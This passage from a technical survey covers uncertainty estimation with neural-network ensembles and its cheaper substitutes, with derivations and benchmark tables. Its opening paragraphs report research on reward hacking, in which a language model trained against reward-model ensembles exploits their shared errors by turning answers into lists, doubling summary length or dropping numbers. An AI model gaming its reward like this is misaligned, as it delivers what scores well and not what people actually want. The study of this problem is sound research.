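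Members that shared pretraining shared more errors. They gave overly high scores to the answers that other members scored highest, while models with different pretraining scored the same answers much lower. Each pretraining run also used a different sample of text, so the spread of an ensemble with separate pretraining includes some data variance. In a test on summaries, a larger reward model rated the selected summary above an ordinary one 85.3 percent of the time when the selection used a single reward model, 87.3 percent when it used five members with shared pretraining, and 90 percent when it used five with separate pretraining.

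Even pretraining the reward models separately did not stop reward hacking. In one preference dataset, about 8 percent of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists. After the language model was trained against the ensemble, about half of its answers were lists, and the same happened when it was trained against three of the five members individually. On other tasks, summaries doubled in length or left out numbers. Since people had not favoured lists in the data, the lists probably scored highly because the members shared an extrapolation error. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that optimization moves answers into regions where all members share such errors.

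Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how search exploits a shared error. Suppose J judges have errors with the same variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ. The variance of their averaged error is

v = σ² (1/J + ρ (J − 1)/J)

If the scoring errors have roughly Gaussian tails, the highest score among K answers overstates that answer's quality by at most √(2v log K) on average, apart from any constant offset for that question. The selected answer's error tends to be positive even if the errors average zero over all answers.

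In one experiment, four judges were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones, which implies a correlation of 0.56. With σ = 1 and 32 answers, the limit is then 2.63 for one judge, 2.15 for four and 1.96 for infinitely many. The true correlation may be lower, because quality was measured with another model, whose own mistakes look like errors shared by all the judges.

They avoided that problem by testing on school mathematics, where the correct answers are known. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each problem, of which about 3 percent were correct. The answer that five judges scored highest was correct for 10 percent of the test problems, although about 37 percent of the problems had a correct answer among the 32. Five judges chose a correct answer more often than one judge did, by 2.8 percentage points on average, and their scores overstated the quality of the chosen answers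 less. Penalizing answers on which the judges disagreed produced one more correct answer in 120 problems, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

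## Cheaper substitutes for a deep ensemble

A deep ensemble of M networks needs M trainings, M sets of weights in storage and M passes through a network for every prediction. When Hofman and colleagues fine-tuned networks for ImageNet, a single network took about 3 hours and an ensemble about 25. Researchers have proposed many cheaper methods, and nearly all of them save by making the members share something:

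| Method | What the members share | Training runs | Sets of weights | Passes per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | training data | M | M | M |
| Snapshot ensemble | one training run | 1, often longer | M | M |
| SWAG, simplest version | one training run | 1 | 2 | M |
| Monte Carlo dropout | all weights | 1 | 1 | M |
| Masksembles | some units | 1 | about 1 | M |
| BatchEnsemble | one weight matrix per layer | 1 | just over 1 | M, in one batch |
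| MIMO | the hidden layers | 1 | just over 1 | 1 |
| Packed-Ensembles | nothing, but each member is narrower | 1 | about 1 | 1 |
| Last-layer ensemble | every layer but the last | 1 | just over 1 | 1 |
| LoRA ensemble | frozen pretrained weights | M short ones | just over 1 | M |
| Distilled student | one network imitates all members | M + 1 | 1 | 1 |

### What sharing does to the spread

Suppose that the members' errors at an input have mean zero, the same variance σ² and the same correlation ρ between any two members. (Here σ² is the variance of a member's error, not the label noise.) The expected spread, with M − 1 in the denominator, is half the expected squared difference between two members:

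½(σ² + σ² − 2ρσ²) = σ²(1 − ρ)

The error of the averaged prediction has variance

(1/M²)[Mσ² + M(M − 1)ρσ²] = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/M)

With independent members, this would be σ²/M. A correlated ensemble of any size therefore does no better than 1/ρ independent members. In multiples of σ²:

| Correlation ρ | Expected spread | Error variance, average of 5 | Error variance, unlimited members | Independent members that unlimited ones are worth |
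|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | unlimited |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.8 | 1.25 |
| 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.968 | 0.96 | 1.04 |

At ρ = 0.8, the spread captures a fifth of the variance, and averaging five members reduces the variance by only 16 percent. A user who assumed the members were independent would divide the spread by five and expect an error variance of 0.04, but the actual error variance is 21 times as large.

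The value of ρ depends on whether the training set varies. If it does, even the members of a deep ensemble are correlated, because they share the data variance. In the shrunken-average example, ρ is 0.064/0.114, or about 0.56, and the spread is 0.44 × 0.114 = 0.05, as before. If the training set is fixed, a deep ensemble has ρ = 0. The rest of this section keeps the training set fixed, so that ρ measures only what a substitute loses relative to a deep ensemble.

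Spread also affects accuracy, because averaging the members' predictions reduces squared error by an amount equal to the spread (with M in the denominator), as Abe and colleagues showed for the Brier score. A substitute with almost no spread therefore gains almost nothing from averaging. It can match a deep ensemble's accuracy only if its individual members are better than independently trained networks.

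### One training run

A snapshot ensemble takes all its members from a single training run. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, falls until the network settles on a solution, and the modeller saves the weights as one member. The rate then jumps up, which pushes the network away from that solution, and the cycle repeats. SWAG (stochastic weight averaging-Gaussian) records the weights at many points late in a run, fits a Gaussian distribution to them, and draws new sets of weights from it at prediction time. Its simplest version treats the weights as independent, so it stores only a mean and a variance for each.

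Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, asked whether ensemble members from one training run can differ as much as members from separate runs. They trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, drew five members in several ways, and measured how much the members' predictions differed on images of house numbers, using a measure proportional to mutual information.

| Source of the five members | Divergence | Relative to separate runs |
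|---|---|---|
| Separate runs | 0.384 | 1 |
| Random steps away from one solution | 0.155 | 0.40 |
| Different moments of one run | 0.153 | 0.40 |
| Gaussian with five main directions | 0.087 | 0.23 |
| Gaussian with independent weights | 0.034 | 0.09 |

Reading the last column as 1 − ρ gives a correlation of about 0.6 for different moments of one run and 0.91 for the simplest Gaussian. These figures are rough because the divergence is not a variance and σ² may differ between methods.

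Fort and colleagues attribute the gap to the shape of the training loss. Networks trained from different random starts end up in separate regions of low loss and make different mistakes. Samples around one solution can lie far apart in weight space and still give nearly the same predictions. Predictions did change along a curved path of low loss between two separate solutions, while accuracy stayed fairly constant.

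Shortly afterwards, Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, put a price on each method in independent networks. For every substitute, they found the smallest deep ensemble with the same log-likelihood on familiar test images, after temperature scaling of both. The methods fell into three groups:

- Snapshot ensembles and a related sampling method with a cyclical learning rate came closest to deep ensembles. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 their value rose almost in proportion to the number of members.
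- SWAG and fast geometric ensembling, which collects members along low-loss paths, came next.
- Monte Carlo dropout, the Laplace approximation and variational inference came last.

Many of the methods needed dozens of members to match a handful of independent networks. This may be because their members are correlated, so adding more soon stops helping as the ensemble approaches the limit of 1/ρ.

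The good result for snapshots is harder to interpret. Gillis and Trappenberg write that snapshots typically stay in one region of low loss, whereas Ashukha and colleagues think they reach several. When Fort and colleagues tested the cyclical sampling method, three cycles of one run gave clearly different functions, but these differed less than the functions from three separate runs. Snapshots did well partly because they had a much larger training budget than the cyclical sampling method. In one case, about 70 snapshots matched 100 independent networks, but Ashukha and colleagues suspect the independent networks had not trained for long enough. On ImageNet, adding more snapshots soon brought little further benefit.

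They also found that averaging one network's predictions over several random crops and flips of the same image rivals most of these methods, with only one network to train. On ImageNet, this came close to a deep ensemble with the same number of forward passes. Like the rest of their study, though, this result concerns the quality of the averaged prediction, and a method that matches the log-likelihood of a five-network ensemble may not match the spread of its predictions.

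### One set of weights

In Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random units at each pass, the modeller's choice of dropout rate directly affects the size of the spread. Take a last layer that computes Σ wᵢhᵢ, where hᵢ is the output of unit i and wᵢ its weight. Switch off each unit with probability q and divide the surviving terms by 1 − q, which preserves the mean. The variance over passes is then

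q/(1 − q) × Σ wᵢ²hᵢ²

Raising q from 0.1 to 0.2 in the same trained network multiplies this variance by 2.25. More training data cannot remove it, because with n units, Σ wᵢ²hᵢ² is at least the squared output divided by n. The variance is therefore positive wherever the output is nonzero, even if the data determine the answer.

*Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in small regression networks with a dropout rate of 0.1. On familiar inputs, the average spread from dropout was 0.013 for Californian house prices and 0.027 for diabetes progression. The average spread from a deep ensemble was at most 0.001 on both.

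Masksembles replaces dropout's random masks with a few fixed ones, each of which defines a member by keeping some units and dropping the others. The overlap between masks controls how much the members share. Identical masks make all the members the same network, while masks with no overlap produce a deep ensemble of narrower networks that share no hidden units.

### BatchEnsemble's rank-one factors

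Wen, Tran and Ba (2020), in *BatchEnsemble*, let the members share one weight matrix W per layer and give each member two short vectors, r for the layer's inputs and s for its outputs. Member k's weight from input a to output b is

W_ab × r_a × s_b

where r and s are that member's own vectors. The matrix of products r_a s_b has rank one, which means that every row is a multiple of every other. In practice nobody has to build the member's matrix. The program scales the layer's inputs by r, multiplies by the shared W, and scales the outputs by s, for all members in the same batch.

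For M members, a BatchEnsemble layer with m inputs and n outputs needs mn + M(m + n) weights, compared with Mmn for a deep ensemble. With 512 inputs, 512 outputs and four members, it needs 266,240 weights instead of 1,048,576, which is 1.6 percent more than a single network. The relative overhead is larger for layers with fewer inputs and outputs. Wen and colleagues report an overhead of 10 percent for four members of a ResNet-32, compared with 300 percent for a deep ensemble. They also note that BatchEnsemble works with any learning-rate schedule, whereas the cyclic schedule of snapshot ensembles conflicts with the one transformers need.

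The shared matrix does restrict the members. For any two inputs and two outputs, the factors cancel in the ratio

(W₁₁ × W₂₂) / (W₁₂ × W₂₁)

so it is the same for every member, while independent networks could have any ratios. Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026), in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, prove an equivalent result: the sets of weights that BatchEnsemble can reach have measure zero among those that a deep ensemble can reach. They take this as a hint that the members will lack diversity.

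That hint is weak, because BatchEnsemble can represent members that have nothing in common. If r and s contain only zeros and ones, they act as masks, and members with non-overlapping masks are independent narrow networks. Training may not find such members, though. Gillis and Trappenberg suggest that the gradient of the shared weights overwhelms the small differences between members.

### Several networks inside one

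MIMO, short for multi-input multi-output, makes members independent by giving them different work during training. Havasi, Jenatton and colleagues (2020), in *Training independent subnetworks for robust prediction*, change only the first and last layers of a network:

1. Widen the first layer so that it takes M inputs side by side, and give the last layer M separate outputs.
2. In training, fill the M places with examples drawn independently, and train each output to predict the label of its own example.
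3. At prediction time, put the same input in all M places and average the outputs.

The other examples carry no information about an output's own label, so each output learns not to depend on them. The network splits into subnetworks. Almost every hidden unit responded to one input and hardly at all to the others. The extra weights increased a large image network from 36.479 million to 36.492 million parameters. One pass gives all M predictions.

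On CIFAR-10, the subnetworks disagreed about as much as independently trained networks did. Some of that disagreement may come from lower accuracy, because each subnetwork gets only part of the network's capacity, and less accurate classifiers make more errors on which they can differ. Havasi and colleagues measured bias and variance directly on a small regression problem and found that adding subnetworks slightly increased the bias of the averaged prediction but reduced its variance by more. On ImageNet, the network lacked the capacity for two fully separate subnetworks, and it performed better when they sometimes trained on the same image and could share features.

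Kirsch suspects that wide networks are ensembles whose members' disagreement cancels before it reaches the output. MIMO comes close to building such an ensemble deliberately, but it gives the members separate outputs, so their disagreement stays visible.

Packed-Ensembles achieve something similar without relying on training to separate the members. They divide every layer into M groups of units and remove all connections between groups, so that each group is a separate member. This reduces a layer's mn weights to mn/M. Doubling the width quadruples the weights, so a network twice as wide with four groups has 4mn/4 = mn weights per layer, as many as the original. Each member is half as wide as the original network and shares only the training data with the others. Since narrower networks tend to disagree more, the spread may exceed that of a full-size deep ensemble, in which case a threshold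 set for one would not suit the other.

A last-layer ensemble shares every layer except the last. Havasi and colleagues found that outputs that shared a body gave nearly identical predictions on all test images. This is unavoidable if the body is frozen and the last layer has a penalty on its weights, because the training loss then has a single minimum and every random start leads to it. Gillis and Trappenberg list several remedies, including a different loss for each output, a term that pushes the outputs apart, and branching earlier in the network, as sub-ensembles do.

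### Accuracy, calibration and spread in 2026

Zamyatin and colleagues compared four methods using four-member ensembles of the same network, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, and measured the spread separately from the other metrics. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. The AUROC measures how well the averaged prediction's confidence identifies images of house numbers.

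| Method | Weights, millions | Training, minutes | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Mutual information on house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 11.17 | 15 | 0.941 | 0.034 | 0.893 | – |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 11.17 | 18 | 0.936 | 0.021 | 0.884 | 0.122 |
| BatchEnsemble | 11.22 | 61 | 0.938 | 0.032 | 0.888 | 0.010 |
| Deep ensemble | 44.71 | 75 | 0.952 | 0.007 | 0.924 | 0.277 |

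BatchEnsemble matched a single network's accuracy and calibration, but its members' predictions had almost no spread. If mutual information is roughly proportional to variance, the members correlated at about 0.96. It also saved little time, because Zamyatin and colleagues repeated every example for each member. Wen and colleagues had divided the examples among the members, which is faster but gives each member less to learn from. Dropout had nearly half the deep ensemble's mutual information but was no better than a single network at recognizing house numbers, which shows that spread alone does not help much.

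Zamyatin and colleagues restored some spread by applying the rank-one factors inside each convolution filter instead of to whole channels. Mutual information rose to 0.043 and the AUROC to 0.911, but accuracy fell to 0.931.

These results contradict those of Wen and colleagues, who reported accuracy and uncertainty competitive with deep ensembles. They used wider networks and trained them for much longer. Zamyatin and colleagues attribute most of the reported gain to that extra capacity, and point out that the earlier benchmark did not measure spread.

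Blørstad and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion on tabular and time-series data. BatchEnsemble with ten members matched or beat a deep ensemble on most measures of accuracy and calibration across seven datasets. Its spread was not always smaller than the deep ensemble's, and on breast tumour records it gave the largest epistemic estimate of the methods tested.

Their test on shifted house prices shows how two ensembles can be equally accurate with very different spreads. They removed the most extreme values of two important features from the training data and put them in the test set. Both ensembles had a root-mean-square error of about 0.18, on prices scaled to run from 0 to 1, which is a squared error of about 0.032. Adding the spread gives the members' own average error:

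| | Squared error of the average | Spread | Average squared error of the members |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchEnsemble | 0.032 | 0.073 | 0.105 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.032 | 0.386 | 0.418 |

BatchEnsemble had a fifth of the deep ensemble's spread because its members were individually about four times as accurate. Sharing weights seems to have stopped the members from extrapolating wildly. BatchEnsemble's smaller spread was also more realistic here, since the deep ensemble's spread was 12 times the squared error of its averaged prediction. The deep ensemble still had a slightly better log-likelihood, perhaps because a few extreme inputs dominate its average spread.

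BatchEnsemble's members differed on tabular data but not on images. Blørstad and colleagues suspect that convolutional networks limit how much members can differ because they already reuse each filter across the image. They acknowledge that this does not explain why Zamyatin and colleagues also found nearly identical members in an ordinary network trained on handwritten digits.

Two other differences may matter. In the small networks for tabular data, the members' own vectors were a large share of the weights. For a dataset of spoken vowels, ten members together needed 3,258 weights, compared with 1,314 for a single network. In the ResNet-18, the vectors added less than half a percent. The starting values also differed. Zamyatin and colleagues drew the entries of r and s from a Gaussian with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, so two members' weights in a layer start with an expected cosine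 similarity of about 1/1.25² = 0.64. Blørstad and colleagues preferred random signs, +1 or −1, which give an expected similarity of zero. An experiment that changed only the starting values would show how much they contribute.

On ImageNet, the benchmark results of Hofman and colleagues agree with those of Zamyatin and colleagues. BatchEnsemble and a sub-ensemble were both worse than a single network at detecting unfamiliar images. The single network's mean AUROC was 0.777 on near and 0.779 on far unfamiliar images, compared with 0.751 and 0.761 for BatchEnsemble and 0.681 and 0.733 for the sub-ensemble. Both methods were also worse at rejecting doubtful predictions, with average accuracies of 0.912 and 0.902 against the single network's 0.927. The Laplace approximation detected unfamiliar images as well as the deep ensemble did, but its average accuracy under rejection was only 0.916, compared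 with the deep ensemble's 0.935. The benchmark does not yet include MIMO or Packed-Ensembles.

### Members that start from one pretrained model

Few users could pretrain five large language models, and Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph (2023), in *LoRA ensembles for large language model fine-tuning*, note that in many settings even five copies would not fit in memory. They build the ensemble from low-rank adapters (LoRA) instead. LoRA freezes a pretrained weight matrix W₀, with m rows and n columns, and trains only a correction to it:

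W = W₀ + BA

where B has m rows and r columns, and A has r rows and n columns. This takes r(m + n) new weights instead of mn. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and r = 8, an adapter has 65,536 weights, about 0.4 percent of the original 16.8 million, so five members add 2 percent. Each member has its own A and B.

Wang and colleagues report consistent improvements in accuracy and uncertainty estimates, and say the overhead is almost the same as the original model's. That is true of memory, but each member still needs its own forward pass because its adapters change the inputs to every later layer.

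LoRA usually starts B at zero, so every member begins as the same pretrained model. In the tangent-kernel account of the spread, this removes the part that comes from different starting functions. The rest comes from the order of the examples and from the random matrix A, which affects how members extend corrections from one input to another. At the start of training, the effect of an example x′ on the prediction at x depends on the average of (a · x)(a · x′) over the r random rows a of A. For x = x′ and Gaussian rows, this average has a relative standard deviation of √(2/r), which is 0.5 for r = 8 and 0.18 for r = 64. Raising the rank should therefore shrink the spread even without new data, just as widening a network does. This prediction comes from a linearized theory, which fine-tuned language models may not follow closely.

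*Uncertainty quantification in fine-tuned LLMs using LoRA ensembles* (2024) treats the ensemble members as samples from an approximate Bayesian posterior. It fine-tunes Mistral-7b, a language model with seven billion weights, on three sets of multiple-choice questions and tracks the entropy measures during training to compare how hard the sets are for the model. Because the posterior is conditional on the pretrained weights, it can represent uncertainty about how to adapt the model to the questions, but not about what the model learned in pretraining.

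The seed error of member j is eⱼ = c + uⱼ, where c comes from the pretraining run and uⱼ from fine-tuning. All members share c, so it cancels from their differences, as the bias does, and their disagreement doesn't measure it. The fraction of the variance due to c is ρ. Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models shared more errors when they shared pretraining, which suggests that ρ can be substantial.

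The effect of starting all members from the same weights probably depends on how far training moves those weights. Fort and colleagues found that random starting weights contribute more to disagreement than the order of the examples. Jiang and colleagues, who trained networks from scratch, measured nearly equal disagreement whether they varied only the starting weights or only the order. Fine-tuning is usually short and starts from a good solution, so fine-tuned members have less opportunity to diverge than networks trained from the same random weights.

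### One student for the whole ensemble

In distillation, the modeller trains a deep ensemble, then trains one student network to reproduce its averaged prediction. This reduces the compute needed for prediction, but not for training. The student can keep much of the ensemble's accuracy and calibration, but not the spread of its members' predictions. If two members predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), the student's target is (0.5, 0.5), the same as if both had predicted (0.5, 0.5).

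Malinin and colleagues proposed a student in 2019 that also keeps the distribution of the members' predictions. Its output is a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over lists of class probabilities with one positive parameter αᵢ per class. Write α₀ for the sum of the parameters. The mean probability of class i is p̄ᵢ = αᵢ/α₀, and its variance is p̄ᵢ(1 − p̄ᵢ)/(α₀ + 1). Summed over classes, the spread is

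U(p̄)/(α₀ + 1)

where U is the quadratic measure 1 − Σ p̄ᵢ². The members that disagree have U = 0.5 and a spread of 0.32, so a Dirichlet with the same mean and spread has α₀ + 1 = 0.5/0.32, or α₀ = 0.56. For the members that agree, α₀ would have to be infinite. The student's training maximizes the likelihood of the members' predictions, which need not match the spread exactly.

The single number α₀ scales every variance, so the Dirichlet cannot represent some patterns of disagreement among the members. For example, if all members give the first of three classes a probability of 0.5 and disagree only about the other two, the Dirichlet still assigns a nonzero variance to the first class's probability.

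The choice of the student's training inputs matters more. Members that have memorized their labels hardly disagree on the training inputs, so a student trained only on those has almost no spread to imitate. Because the ensemble supplies the targets, a modeller can add other inputs, such as altered or unlabelled images. On inputs unlike any of these, α₀ is one network's extrapolation, and the student's training does not ensure that α₀ falls where the members would have disagreed.

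## Estimating the reducible error directly

Even a perfect substitute for a deep ensemble would reproduce only the disagreement among its members, not the errors they share. Jiménez and colleagues conclude that no method that represents epistemic uncertainty as a distribution over predictions can fully estimate it, because such a method has no access to the true probabilities. Extra labels provide some of that access, either by training a second model to predict errors on held-out labels or by collecting several labels for the same input. Credal ensembles need no extra labels and replace the averaged prediction with a set of distributions.

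| Method | What it measures | Extra data | Guarantee under distribution shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct error prediction | the predictor's whole error, minus estimated noise | held-out labels and a noise estimate | none |
| Two labels per input | noise and reducible error, averaged over groups of inputs | pairs of independent labels | none |
| Many labels per input | also how the true probabilities vary within a group | many independent labels per input | none |
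| Credal ensemble, seeds only | seed variance | none | none |
| Credal ensemble, assumed shifts | seed variance and perhaps some bias | none | none |

### Training a second model to predict the error

Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *DEUP*, define epistemic uncertainty as the excess risk, their name for a trained predictor's reducible error at an input. For the averaged prediction of an ensemble under squared error, this is (b + d + ē)², with the bias b and the training-set shift d as before and ē for the average of the members' seed errors. The method, direct epistemic uncertainty prediction (DEUP), has four steps:

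1. Train the main predictor, and keep some labelled examples out of its training set.
2. Compute its loss on each of these held-out examples.
3. Train a second model, the error predictor, to predict that loss from the input.
4. At a new input, subtract an estimate of the noise from the predicted loss.

The two ensembles in the shrunken-average example have the same spread but are centred on 1.84 and 1.36. With unlimited members, their expected squared errors on fresh labels are 1.026 and 1.410. Subtracting the noise of 1 leaves the true reducible errors, 0.026 and 0.410.

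These small differences are hard to estimate when the noise is large. If the noise is Gaussian, a single squared error of the second ensemble has a standard deviation of about 1.9, so reaching a standard error of 0.1 at one input takes about 360 labels. Someone with that many labels would do better to average them and use the average as the prediction. The error predictor is useful when it can pool labels from many inputs, because the size of the error may follow a pattern, such as growing where training data are sparse, even if its sign is unpredictable.

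The noise estimate is the method's main weakness. Lahlou and colleagues consider three cases:

- If the labels have no noise, as in a deterministic simulation, there is nothing to subtract.
- If several labels exist for the same input, their sample variance estimates the noise.
- Otherwise, they subtract nothing. The result is an estimate of the total error, which is too high for the reducible part and ranks inputs properly only if the noise is similar everywhere.

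The noise output of a network trained with the Gaussian likelihood cannot be subtracted from the expected loss to estimate the reducible error. On held-out data, this output approaches the expected loss itself, so the difference would approach zero.

Lahlou and colleagues focused mainly on learners that choose which inputs to label next. In this setting, each new point provides an out-of-sample error before it joins the training set. But the main predictor changes every time it is retrained, so an error predictor that uses only the input soon goes out of date. They therefore give the error predictor additional features, such as the density of training data near the input and the variance of an ensemble or a Gaussian process. The observed errors determine how much weight the variance gets relative to the other features.

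They tested the method on networks trained on CIFAR-10, using images of house numbers as unfamiliar inputs. When computing the loss on these images, they treated "none of the ten classes" as the right answer.

| Method | Rank correlation with the loss on house numbers | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.287 | 0.894 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.381 | 0.933 |
| DEUP | 0.426 | 0.933 |

DEUP ranked the errors better than the ensemble and detected the house numbers equally well. Its error predictor had not seen any house numbers, but unlike the ensemble, it had learned from errors on unfamiliar classes. Lahlou and colleagues produced these errors by leaving whole classes out of the main network's training. In another test, on the combined effect of pairs of cancer drugs, an ensemble's error bars were consistently too small, while DEUP's had the right order of magnitude.

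DEUP has no guarantee under distribution shift, because the error predictor must extrapolate too. Its advantage over the spread is that a modeller who has labelled examples of the expected shift can train the error predictor on them. Some methods described earlier are simple versions of the same idea. Mehdi and colleagues trained a classifier on known errors to recognize unreliable molecular predictions, and the airflow study fitted one constant to rescale the spread.

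### What a second label reveals

With one label per input, nobody can separate noise from ignorance without further assumptions. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota et al., 2024) gives the example of a model that predicts from an X-ray whether a bone needs a cast. Suppose the model predicts a 50 percent chance for every scan in a large group. Half the labels will be positive if every scan is ambiguous, but also if half the scans clearly show that a cast is needed and the other half that it isn't.

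Now suppose two doctors label each scan independently. They disagree on half of the scans if the scans are ambiguous, and always agree if the scans are clear.

To make this exact, let p be the true probability of label 1 at an input, and let it vary among the inputs in the group. At any one input, the chance that both labels are 1 is p × p. Averaging over the group gives

P(first label is 1) = E[p]

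P(both labels are 1) = E[p²]

The variance of the true probabilities within the group is therefore

Var(p) = P(both labels are 1) − P(first label is 1)²

The average noise, E[p(1 − p)], equals P(first label is 1) − P(both labels are 1), which is half the rate at which the two labels differ.

| | All scans ambiguous | Half clearly positive, half clearly negative |
|---|---|---|
| Share of labels that are 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
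| Share of pairs with two 1s | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Variance of p | 0 | 0.25 |
| Average noise | 0.25 | 0 |

The same calculation resolves the earlier case of an ensemble whose members cast 80 percent of their votes for class 1. If each input had an 80 percent chance of being labeled class 1, both labels would be class 1 for 64 percent of inputs, whereas the figure would be 80 percent if every input's label were certain.

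If the model predicts some number c for the whole group, its average squared error in probability is

E[(p − c)²] = Var(p) + (E[p] − c)²

The last term is ordinary miscalibration, which can be estimated from one label per input. Two labels per input therefore give the whole reducible error, averaged over the group. They do not show which inputs in the group have the largest errors, or how much of the error is bias and how much is data variance.

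A similar formula holds in regression. For two fresh labels y₁ and y₂ at the same input,

E[(y₁ − ŷ)(y₂ − ŷ)] = (f − ŷ)²

because the two noise terms are independent and average to zero. DEUP with repeated labels leads to the same quantity. The sample variance of two labels is (y₁ − y₂)²/2, and subtracting it from the average of the two squared errors leaves exactly (y₁ − ŷ)(y₂ − ŷ).

The labels must be independent given the input. If the doctors see each other's notes, they agree too often, and the formula includes some of the noise in the reducible error. Some outcomes, such as whether a particular patient recovers, happen only once, so there is no second label.

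### Models that predict pairs of labels

Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, train a network to predict both labels of a pair. The title refers to an exam: a student who already knows the answer gains nothing by copying from a neighbour. Let p̂(y) be the network's probability for label y, and p̂(y | y) its probability for y after it has received y as the other label of the pair. The estimated squared error of p̂(y) is

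V = p̂(y) × (p̂(y | y) − p̂(y))

This is the variance formula from the last section with predicted probabilities in place of observed frequencies. For the ambiguous X-rays, knowing the other label leaves the predicted probability at 0.5, so V = 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0. For the clear ones, it raises the probability to 1, so V = 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25.

Johnson and colleagues prove that V is right on average if the network's predictions for pairs are calibrated. By Chebyshev's inequality, the gap between the predicted and true probability then reaches √(V/β) for at most a fraction β of inputs. If V is 0.0005, for example, at least 95 percent of inputs have a true probability within 0.1 of the prediction.

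Real networks are never perfectly calibrated, so the paper also gives a correction for binary labels that works with any model. The correction uses a separate set of label pairs to find how much V must be scaled up for the bound to hold. The paper cites a 2020 result by Barber that no such guarantee is possible with single labels unless one assumes something about the true probabilities. The correction can need a lot of data, and the paper's demonstration on a one-dimensional problem used a million pairs. The guarantee covers only new inputs drawn at random from the same distribution as the label pairs.

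They tested the approach on CIFAR-10H, in which at least 50 people labelled each of 10,000 photographs, so the true label probabilities are approximately known. A harder version added classes and scrambled the centre of each image. The table compares each method's predicted squared error with its actual squared error. SNGP is a network designed to be sensitive to the distance between inputs.

| Method | Predicted | Actual | Predicted, harder version | Actual, harder version |
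|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble of eight | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| SNGP, single labels | 0.005 | 0.052 | 0.033 | 0.145 |
| Ordinary network, pairs | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| SNGP, pairs | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The ensemble's spread was about a quarter of its actual error on the standard task. On the harder task, the error nearly tripled but the spread did not change. The pair-trained networks estimated their error much more accurately on both tasks. They had no more labels than the other networks, which trained on the same two labels as separate examples. Some pair-trained networks overfit and gave negative variances, so Johnson and colleagues added a penalty to discourage this.

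The method also works when the output is text. A small language model was trained on pairs of true statements about the digits of π, and its confidence in a statement was measured by the ratio p̂(y)/p̂(y | y). For a digit that the model had not learned, the confidence was 0.53 for the statement that it was even and 0.29 for the statement that it was six. The ratio never exceeds 1 in a calibrated model, but it sometimes exceeded 10,000 when this model generated a malformed sentence, because no training pair contained such a sentence.

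Repeated labels can also expose a missing input feature. In a simulated game, Johnson and colleagues trained a model on pairs of expert routes past a frozen lake with one unsafe patch. The experts always knew where the patch was, but the model's input showed it only half the time. When the patch is hidden, its location is noise under the definition used so far, because that definition depends on the model's inputs. But both routes in a pair avoided the same patch, so the method counted uncertainty about its location as epistemic. With the patch hidden, the model rejected routes across the lake and went around it.

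### When an ensemble's own formulas are right

Ahdritz and colleagues show that the usual split into average entropy and mutual information is correct if a predictor has higher-order calibration. This condition applies to any predictor that outputs a mixture of distributions, such as an ensemble with equal weight on each member. It requires that, among all inputs that receive the same mixture, the true distributions occur in the same proportions as the mixture's components. The average entropy then equals the average true noise over those inputs. The mutual information equals the average KL divergence from the true distributions to their mean, which is the reducible error of the averaged prediction.

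Higher-order calibration is stricter than Hoarau's epistemic calibration, which constrains only the average label. In the earlier example, two equally common inputs had true probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, and the members' predictions had the same distribution, with mean 0.5, at both. Higher-order calibration requires half the members to predict 0.3 and the other half 0.7. The spread is then 0.04, which matches the squared error of the mean prediction at each input, 0.2². Training a deep ensemble does not ensure that its members meet this condition.

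A modeller can obtain such a mixture from an ordinary classifier after training. The modeller groups inputs with similar predictions, collects k independent labels for each input in a calibration set, and records the share of each class among the k labels. The shares in each group form its mixture. When the classes are binary, k labels per input determine the averages of p, p², up to pᵏ. Two labels per input are therefore enough for the quadratic measure of noise, while entropy needs more.

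The guarantee for the full mixture is weak unless k, the number of labels per input, is large. Even with unlimited inputs, the bound on the remaining error is the number of classes divided by 2√k, on a scale where the largest possible distance is 2. This bound is 0.1 for two classes and 100 labels per input, but 0.71 for ten classes and 50 labels. The number of inputs needed also grows quickly. To match the distribution of k-label shares to within 0.1 with 95 percent confidence, the paper's formula requires about 1,000 inputs per group with two classes and two labels per input, and nearly 13 million with ten classes and ten labels per input.

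In practice, far fewer images per group may be enough. On CIFAR-10H, Ahdritz and colleagues calibrated a classifier with 5,000 images in 100 groups, an average of 50 per group. Their noise estimates still became more accurate with more labels per image, and using more than two clearly helped. The images with the highest share of epistemic uncertainty mostly showed objects that people could easily identify, but from odd angles or in tight crops. Those with the highest share of aleatoric uncertainty were mostly blurry or ambiguous.

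A distribution shift can break this guarantee, and that of Johnson and colleagues, without any visible sign. Suppose all the scans with a 50 percent prediction were ambiguous at the hospital that supplied the label pairs, so the estimated reducible error is zero. If another hospital's scanner produces clear scans that the model cannot classify, the model may give them 50 percent predictions too. Their true probabilities are 0 or 1, so the squared error is 0.25 rather than the estimated zero. Ahdritz and colleagues leave the detection of unfamiliar inputs as an open question.

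### Sets of distributions instead of an average

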